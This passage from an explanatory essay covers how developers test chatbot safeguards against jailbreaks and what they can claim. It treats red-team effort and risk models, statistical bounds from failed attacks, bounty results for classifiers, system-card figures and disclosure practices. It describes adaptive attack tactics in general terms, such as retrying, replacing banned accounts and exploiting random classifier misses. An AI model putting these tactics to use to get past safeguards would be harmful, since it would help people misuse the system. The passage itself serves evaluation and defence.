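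The groups may also differ in how much harm each success causes, though the best jailbreakers are not necessarily the most dangerous abusers. If a skilled attacker's success caused 50 times as much harm as anyone else's, the 60 skilled successes in the original example would account for 96% of the total harm.

### From red-team effort to expected harm

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe how a developer could connect tests of its safeguards to expected harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. Theirs is for a hypothetical developer, and it concerns novices with less than $30,000 who want to cause large-scale harm. The basic unit is a project in which such a person spends more than two weeks trying. (The paper calls this a "misuse attempt", which is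 different from a single attempt at a jailbreak.)

The developer first asks experts to write a set of requests that someone carrying out such a project would need to make. A red team, people the developer pays to attack its own system, then tries to get answers. They can use any messages they like, choose the easiest requests first, and buy or copy jailbreaks as a real abuser could. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. This produces a curve for each red-team member showing how many requests they have fulfilled after a given amount of time.

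Closing the red team's accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer tells the team when it would have been banned and adds time to its score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account. The added time therefore plays the same role as $d$ and $m$ in the formulas for bans.

Clymer and colleagues use time where most studies use an attack success rate, but the two are related. If each independent try takes five minutes and works 1% of the time, an attacker needs an average of 100 tries, or a little over eight hours, for each answer. An attacker with a universal jailbreak might need only five minutes per answer.

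#### The risk model

The next step is to ask how many people would give up because of the delay. The expected harm per year is

$$R=nD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt,$$

where $n$ is the number of projects a year and $D$ is the average damage from a successful one. The function $f(t)$ describes how long people are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ is the chance that a project of length $t$ succeeds. The developer calculates $R$ with no AI assistant, with an assistant that has no safeguards, and with the safeguarded assistant. Subtracting the first result from the third gives the risk that the safeguarded assistant adds.

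Experts estimate the success curve without an assistant. Tests of the model's dangerous abilities help them estimate $p_{\text{pre}}$, the curve for an assistant without safeguards. The red team's results then give the curve for the safeguarded one:

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

Without safeguards, a person who makes $Q$ requests a day needs $r/Q$ days to get $r$ answers. With safeguards, the same person needs an extra $E(r)$ days, and some people will give up before then.

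The table gives a simplified example with invented numbers, in which the safeguards triple the time needed. Three months of work therefore achieves what one month would have achieved without them.

| Time the person will spend | Projects a year | Success with no assistant | Success with no safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 0.1% | 4% | 1% |
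| 6 months | 10 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.13 | 2.80 | 0.50 |

The assistant adds 2.67 successful projects a year without safeguards and 0.37 with them. If each success does $100 million of damage, the safeguards reduce the added harm from $267 million a year to $37 million. The entire reduction in this example comes from people giving up, because anyone who kept trying could still get a harmful answer.

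#### A sudden universal jailbreak

If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, the extra time $E(r)$ falls almost to zero and the safeguarded assistant becomes as dangerous as the unsafeguarded one. In the example, expected successes would rise from 0.5 a year towards 2.8, but not immediately, because attackers would still need weeks or months to finish their projects.

Clymer and colleagues simulated this delay. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the developer's limit, so they concluded that fixing the problem or restricting access within one month would be fast enough. They acknowledge that the argument doesn't work for harms that need only a few answers and a few days. A fraudster who wants one convincing email could finish long before the developer responds.

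#### Where the model could go wrong

The model treats projects as independent and assumes that a fixed number start each year, at a steady rate. The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change this rate. But a widely shared jailbreak helps many people at once, and publicity could encourage others to begin. The model further assumes that people make the same requests with safeguards as without, and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time a project takes. Clymer and colleagues say some of their assumptions are false, but that a developer can choose the inputs so that the errors exaggerate the risk.

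The red team consists of adaptive attackers who should be more skilled than the average novice, so the measured delay should be shorter than most real abusers would face. But a few outsiders may be more skilled than anyone on the red team and may share their methods, so the paper asks the developer to keep testing after release and to watch for jailbreaks on social media and black markets.

Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They also warn that if a developer makes only pessimistic assumptions, the estimates may cause so many false alarms that they become a needless burden.

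*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) instead combines estimates of the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of completing each step of an attack, and the resulting damage. Experts estimate how AI changes these figures, and a simulation draws many random values from their estimates to produce a range of possible harm. The range shows the uncertainty more clearly than a single figure does, but its accuracy depends on the experts' judgement.

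### Are jailbroken answers useful?

A judge may mark an answer as harmful even though it is wrong. If jailbreaks made models much less capable, an attack success rate would exaggerate the danger. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether jailbreaks do this by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems, and then jailbreaking them. Some jailbreaks got past the refusals but reduced accuracy by up to 92%.

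More capable models lose much less of their performance when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using multiple-choice questions about biology and other sciences. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its usual score, while the stronger Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it had the most time to reason. The strongest attack reduced Opus 4.6's score by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

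The performance loss from jailbreaking may be larger on longer tasks. In a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 acting as an agent, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%. But even after a large percentage loss, a strong model may be more useful than a weaker one that hasn't been jailbroken. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 beat Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five sets of questions.

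#### Does a correct answer help someone do harm?

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Of the novices with model access, 89.6% said they had little difficulty getting information with possible dangerous uses despite the models' safeguards. For them, the extra time $E(r)$ in the Clymer model may have been close to zero.

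Laboratory work is harder. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work for eight weeks with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The models had no separate filters for dangerous content. The participants carried out harmless tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

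Only nine people finished, so this result doesn't show that the models were useless. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is one of the few direct measurements of the difference between $p_{\text{none}}$ and $p_{\text{pre}}$, the success curves without an assistant and with an unsafeguarded one.

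It is also out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Better advice should help novices get further, but we won't know how much further until somebody repeats the trial with current models.

### The inputs nobody has measured well

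Developers know far more about how often attacks succeed than about the people who carry them out. Nobody has good figures for how many people start a serious misuse project each year or how long they persist. Clymer and colleagues would ask experts to estimate these numbers, but *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) warns that experts who review a finished model may shift their own estimates towards its results.

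The chance of a ban after a failed attack should be easier to measure, since developers have the records. They could also pay testers to find out what replacing a banned account costs. How quickly a working jailbreak spreads to other abusers is harder to observe because much of the sharing is private. The damage from a successful attack is hardest to estimate for rare disasters, which have few precedents.

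These uncertainties multiply. Suppose an estimate of harm is the product of five numbers, including the ASR, each of which could be three times too high or too low. If all five errors point the same way, the estimate is wrong by a factor of 243. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical uncertainty is a factor of about 12 ($3^{\sqrt5}$). Measuring the ASR perfectly would reduce this factor only to 9.

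Comparing two versions of a system avoids some of the uncertainty. In the simplified example, the safeguards removed 86% of the harm that the assistant would have added. The total number of projects and the damage from each success cancel out of that percentage. It still depends on how long people are willing to persist and on the success curves, and it holds only if the safeguards don't change who attacks or what they try to do.

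## What can a developer claim about the safety of a deployed chatbot?

Because estimates of total harm are so uncertain, developers often make narrower claims, such as that their chatbot blocks a known jailbreak or that skilled testers failed to break it. These claims can be roughly ranked by strength, and stronger ones generally need more evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
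|---|---|---|
| The chatbot blocks these known scripts | Repeated tests of each script on the current version | A script that still works |
| It resists this kind of adaptive attacker at this budget | Many runs by that attacker, scored by a separate judge | A success rate above the stated limit |
| Misuse takes at least this much effort | Timed attacks by skilled people who may copy jailbreaks and replace banned accounts | A cheaper method, including a newly published jailbreak |
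| Expected harm is below this threshold | Effort measurements, plus estimates of how many people attack, how long they persist and what damage they do | Better estimates that put the harm above the threshold |
| Nobody can break it | A proof that covers every possible message | One success |

These claims can be ranked only roughly, because a stronger claim doesn't always imply a weaker one. For example, expected harm could be low even without safeguards if the chatbot lacks the information needed to help with a weapon.

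If a chatbot fails one static test, the claim that nobody can break it is false. The claim that a certain attacker succeeds less than 5% of the time could still be true, because it allows some successes. Passing a static test is much weaker evidence than failing one, as the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule showed.

When Anthropic restored access to Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, it made a claim about a known script. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier blocked the jailbreak behind the US export controls in over 99% of cases. The classifier is useful against people who copy the jailbreak, but the figure doesn't cover those who alter it. The risk from the remaining failures also depends on whether they are random. If 1% of attempts got through at random, an attacker could keep trying until one worked.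 If the classifier instead missed the same few requests every time, repeating the others would not help.

A claim about how much effort it takes to break a chatbot's safeguards needs a number so that others can check it. In June 2026 Anthropic described breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The jailbreak that led to the export controls didn't refute this claim, because "extremely difficult" doesn't specify a number of hours or a type of attacker. A claim that a skilled tester would need at least 100 hours could have been checked.

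### How much do failed attacks prove?

Suppose that an attacker makes $n$ independent attempts and they all fail. If each attempt has a true success rate of $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a tester makes 100 attempts and all of them fail, the upper bound on the true success rate is about 3%, because at any higher rate the tester would see at least one success more than 95% of the time. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a success.

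Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with Claude Fable 5.1 in September, reports two such results. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker that tried to get useful answers to 100 harmful questions and failed on all of them. Its true success rate on similar questions could still be as high as about 3%. The same attacker produced no working exploit (code that uses a software flaw to break in) in 24 other scenarios, where its true success rate could be as high as about 12%.

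These bounds apply only to that attacker, with the same budget and information. They also assume that the judge recognises every success. If the judge recognises only a fraction, TPR, of successes, the bound rises to about $3/(n\cdot\text{TPR})$. With 300 apparent failures and a judge that catches 60% of successes, the upper bound is about 1.7% instead of 1%.

A more common danger is counting attempts as independent when they aren't. Another company, Trajectory Labs, sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests. Many of those requests were steps in the same attack and came from the same few people, so the 0.05% bound obtained by dividing 3 by 6,500 is meaningless. Similarly, a tester who sends 100 requests 30 times each has made 3,000 attempts but tried only 100 different requests.

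A developer can also invalidate the calculation by fixing each jailbreak that testers find and then testing the repaired chatbot on the same attacks. A pass shows that the repairs worked, but a bound for new attacks requires new attempts on the repaired version.

Researchers often leave out this kind of uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks. Only 16% of those articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

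### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the most heavily attacked chatbot safeguards. Sharma, Tong and colleagues described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate many examples of each. They trained one classifier to check the user's messages and another to check the chatbot's reply as it appears. They aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, particularly for chemical and biological weapons, where an attacker would need many detailed answers.

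| Test | Attackers | Estimated effort | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty on a prototype, 2024 | 183 active participants | Over 3,000 hours | None |
| Public challenge on a revised version, February 2025 | 339 participants | About 3,700 hours | One |
| Tests of the successor, published in 2026 | Red team | Over 1,700 hours | None |

In the bounty, participants could earn up to $15,000 by getting the chatbot to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. They were adaptive attackers, since they could read the replies and keep trying for two months. An answer counted only if it was about as detailed as one from a model without the classifiers. Nobody succeeded, but the result applied to a prototype that Anthropic could not reasonably have offered to the public, because it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

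The revised version was more practical. Its classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and took 23.7% more computing to run. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, they cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then invited the public to try to get this version to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got through all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

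The public challenge did not contradict the bounty result. If people find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, finding none in $H$ hours puts an upper bound of about $3/H$ per hour on that rate. For the bounty's 3,000 hours, the bound is one every 1,000 hours, so 3,700 hours of similar attacks might have produced three or four. The steady rate is a simplification, because attackers differ in skill and learn as they go, and the two tests used different classifiers and questions. Still, 3,000 hours of testing can guarantee little about a popular chatbot. If its users spent 10,000 hours a month attacking it, the same bound would allow ten new universal jailbreaks a month.

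Anthropic's claims were fairly modest. The 2025 paper reported that no bounty participant had found a universal jailbreak that drew answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's to most of the questions. Anthropic said that some universal jailbreaks might still get through, but argued that they would take far more effort to find. The results of the public challenge are consistent with both claims, though they would have refuted a claim that nobody could break the system.

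*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, whose main classifier reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it, because a reply can look harmless by itself. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. In more than 1,700 hours, testers found no universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that gets answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. They did find one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

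The successor refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. For a service with a million conversations a day, that is 500 refusals a day, compared with 3,800 extra refusals from the revised 2025 version. Such refusals affect which safeguards a developer keeps. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce mistaken refusals, but still barred work that could be used for harm, such as virology and toxicology. After a change of this size, a developer needs to retest the safeguards before repeating an earlier claim about them.

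### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind report

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's published tests of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards used four sets of attackers:

| Attacker | Size of the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 calls to the chatbot per task, with eight runs per model | About as robust as Fable 5 |
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak, and no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
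| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | No output that an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker | 24 code scenarios, 100 harmful questions and 100 with both harmful and legitimate uses | No working exploits, and useful answers to two of the 200 questions |

Anthropic's own attacker was a language model without safety training, acting as a human tester. It was told when the safeguards blocked a message and could go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A program checked whether it achieved a concrete goal, such as taking over a test computer, so the score did not depend on how harmful a reply looked. However, eight runs per task are too few to establish much about any single task. Even if the attacker failed all eight, its true success rate on that task could be as high as 31%.

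The phrase "from Fable 5.1 alone" matters because Trajectory Labs' testers did end up with a working exploit in four sessions, but relied on a second, less capable model for the critical parts. Anthropic notes that these attacks took a lot of manual work and were specific to each task. It also expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided. This could be tested by having the same testers use the weaker model by itself for as long. If it failed, then Fable 5.1's answers had made a real difference, even though its safeguards permitted each one.

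Anthropic concludes from these tests that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak", but says it doesn't expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust. Anthropic judges a jailbreak's severity by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can obtain it. A critical jailbreak has to be serious on all four measures. The resulting scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to SecurityBrief UK.

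A jailbreak that works on every task but is hard to obtain might therefore not count as critical. It could become critical if somebody posted it online, even with no change to the jailbreak or the chatbot. Anthropic's statement rules out the most dangerous situation at the time of the tests, but a reader interested in the following months would also want to know about jailbreaks that could become critical if published.

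These tests covered only hacking. To test responses to other harmful requests, Anthropic ran the model without the extra safeguards it adds in production. The model gave undesirable answers to single harmful messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, though the results improved with the standing instructions used on Anthropic's own website. A model can therefore hold steady on one measure and get worse on another, so developers need to state which type of harm and which safeguards a safety claim covers.

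#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates static jailbreak tests from multi-turn ones. OpenAI also ran regression tests, which repeat jailbreaks from earlier test periods to check that they still fail. It then ran new rounds of attacks with its latest automated attackers, alongside tests by people inside and outside the company. The regression tests support a claim about known scripts, while the new rounds are evidence about adaptive attackers.

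On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring, so a request that the model accepts may still fail. It applies a more cautious setting to accounts that it considers higher risk, so an attacker whose failures attract attention could face a stricter chatbot on later attempts. A formula that treats attempts as independent would then overstate the attacker's chances.

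OpenAI concludes that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. This can be true even though SEMA-Auto, the adaptive program described earlier, succeeded against GPT-6 Astra 61.0% of the time on AdvBench, because OpenAI's claim is only relative to the earlier model. SEMA-Auto had also practised extensively on GPT-6 Astra, and its requests and judge were different from OpenAI's.

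#### Google DeepMind

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a narrower claim about the probes they helped put into Gemini. They tested versions of these classifiers on existing jailbreaks, long documents, multi-turn conversations and the automated attacker described earlier. They concluded that the probes could match the accuracy of language-model classifiers that need much more compute, but that their methods "do not significantly reduce" the success of adaptive attacks.

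The probe can still stop people who ask directly or make little effort to hide what they want. It decides the clear cases by itself and passes uncertain ones to a language model. This costs about one-fiftieth as much as using the language model for everything. The researchers gave the most weight to avoiding false alarms, because requests for help with a cyberattack closely resemble requests for help defending against one.

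All such results apply only to the versions tested. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the model's general availability to strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) eight days later. The September tests are useful evidence about what to expect from these successors, but they can't establish a success rate for either.

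### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is a government research organisation that tests advanced models, often before release. In *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025), it recommends a five-step process. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, plans the safeguards, and gathers evidence about whether they are sufficient. The developer then plans how to keep assessing them after release, and justifies its conclusion that the evidence and the assessment plan are sufficient.

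Stating the requirement before the test prevents a developer from changing it afterwards. Fable 5's launch shows how easily people can disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker announced a jailbreak soon after the release, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one. Anthropic later published a list of the harms that Fable 5's classifiers are and are not meant to prevent. If Anthropic had published this list at launch, outsiders could have checked the hacker's results against it.

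The institute's testers sometimes have far more access than any outsider. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, models with some protections removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some safeguards so that the testers could examine others separately. If these testers fail to find a jailbreak, their failure is stronger evidence that the safeguards work than a failure by ordinary users. Any jailbreak they do find reveals a weakness that the developer should fix, but not how long an outsider would take to find it.

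The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) stated that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. But for two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. Both models would fail a test that checked only whether a jailbreak exists.

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, found that both models could break into a realistic company network by themselves after testers disabled their cybersecurity safeguards. The institute notes that the results don't reflect public use, where the safeguards are on. But they do show what the models could do for someone who got past those safeguards, so they are relevant to a claim about expected harm. A developer with such a capable model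 needs stronger evidence about jailbreaks than it would for a model that failed the same test.

### Does worst-case testing condemn every system?

Nasr and colleagues broke all twelve defences they attacked, and the UK institute broke every system it examined. A critic might object that such tests are useless for deciding what to release. If every chatbot fails, a developer with careful safeguards gets the same result as one with none, and so has less reason to invest in safeguards. The attackers in these tests may also have more skill, time or access than almost anyone who actually misuses a chatbot.

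This is a good objection to a pass-or-fail test, but not to using strong attackers. The same attackers can measure how much time they need, as in the change from ten minutes to seven hours, how many accounts they lose and how many tasks their jailbreak covers. A developer that watches for misuse and repairs weaknesses quickly can then make a limited claim, for example that a jailbreak takes skilled people several days to find and usually stops working within a week. In the risk model by Clymer and colleagues, these delays reduce harm because some people give up and others run out of time.

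However, the limited claim has to match the harm. Repairs come too late to stop a quick fraud. Developers also can't repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so worst-case tests are the right ones for downloadable models.

Claims about effort also go out of date. Seven hours of expert work might deter a curious teenager, but not an organised group, and automated attackers may do the same work at a much lower cost next year. A developer should therefore put a date on any claim about effort and repeat the tests when better attack programs appear, even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

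### What should a developer disclose?

Ulurmak and Kurban found that chatbots from different organisations are hard to compare because the organisations use such different threat models, attempt budgets and judges. In their own survey, they recorded the target model, the judge, the attacker's assumed access and the number of attempts for each attack result where possible. For each defence, they recorded its robustness and its drawbacks for ordinary users. They did not treat a high attack success rate as stronger evidence if the attempt budget or the judge was unclear.

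For adaptive attackers, readers need a few more details. The comparisons described earlier show how much each of them can change a result.

| What to disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact version, and which safeguards were on | A test of the model alone may not apply to the finished product |
| Who or what attacked, including any practice on the target | SEMA's success rate on GPT-5.4 rose from 9.0% to 70.6% after practice |
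| What the attacker saw: replies, block notices, judge scores or word probabilities | Extra signals can help an attacker in ways that ordinary users cannot copy |
| The maximum number of turns, retries, attempts, hours and accounts | SEMA's success rate on GPT-6 Astra rose from 26.4% to 67.9% with ten attempts instead of one |
| Whether the chatbot and the attacker start afresh after a failure | In one of Jain and colleagues' experiments, success fell from 57% to 31% when the defender could see earlier rounds |
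| What counts as success, who judged it, and whether an answer at any turn counted | One program's success rate on GPT-4o fell by 69 points when three judges had to agree |
| The number of successes and trials, with the uncertainty | No successes in 24 trials is much weaker evidence than none in 3,000 |
| How many harmless requests the safeguards refused | A chatbot that refuses everything would pass any jailbreak test |
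| Which weaknesses the developer repaired, how long it took, and whether new attacks followed | Old attacks can confirm a repair but can't show that the chatbot resists new ones |

A developer can publish all of this without revealing any jailbreaks. It could give the jailbreak messages to an outside body, such as the UK institute, which could confirm the results without helping attackers.

A claim with these details can be short. A developer might write: "In March, we tested version 4 of our chatbot with every safeguard on. Twenty paid testers, who saw only the chatbot's replies, each spent 40 hours on ten listed requests and could replace banned accounts. Two experts judged the answers, and no tester got usable help with more than three requests. The safeguards blocked 0.1% of ordinary conversations." A reader could then work out that up to 14% of similar testers might do better in the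 same time, and decide whether the people they worry about are more skilled or more patient than those twenty.
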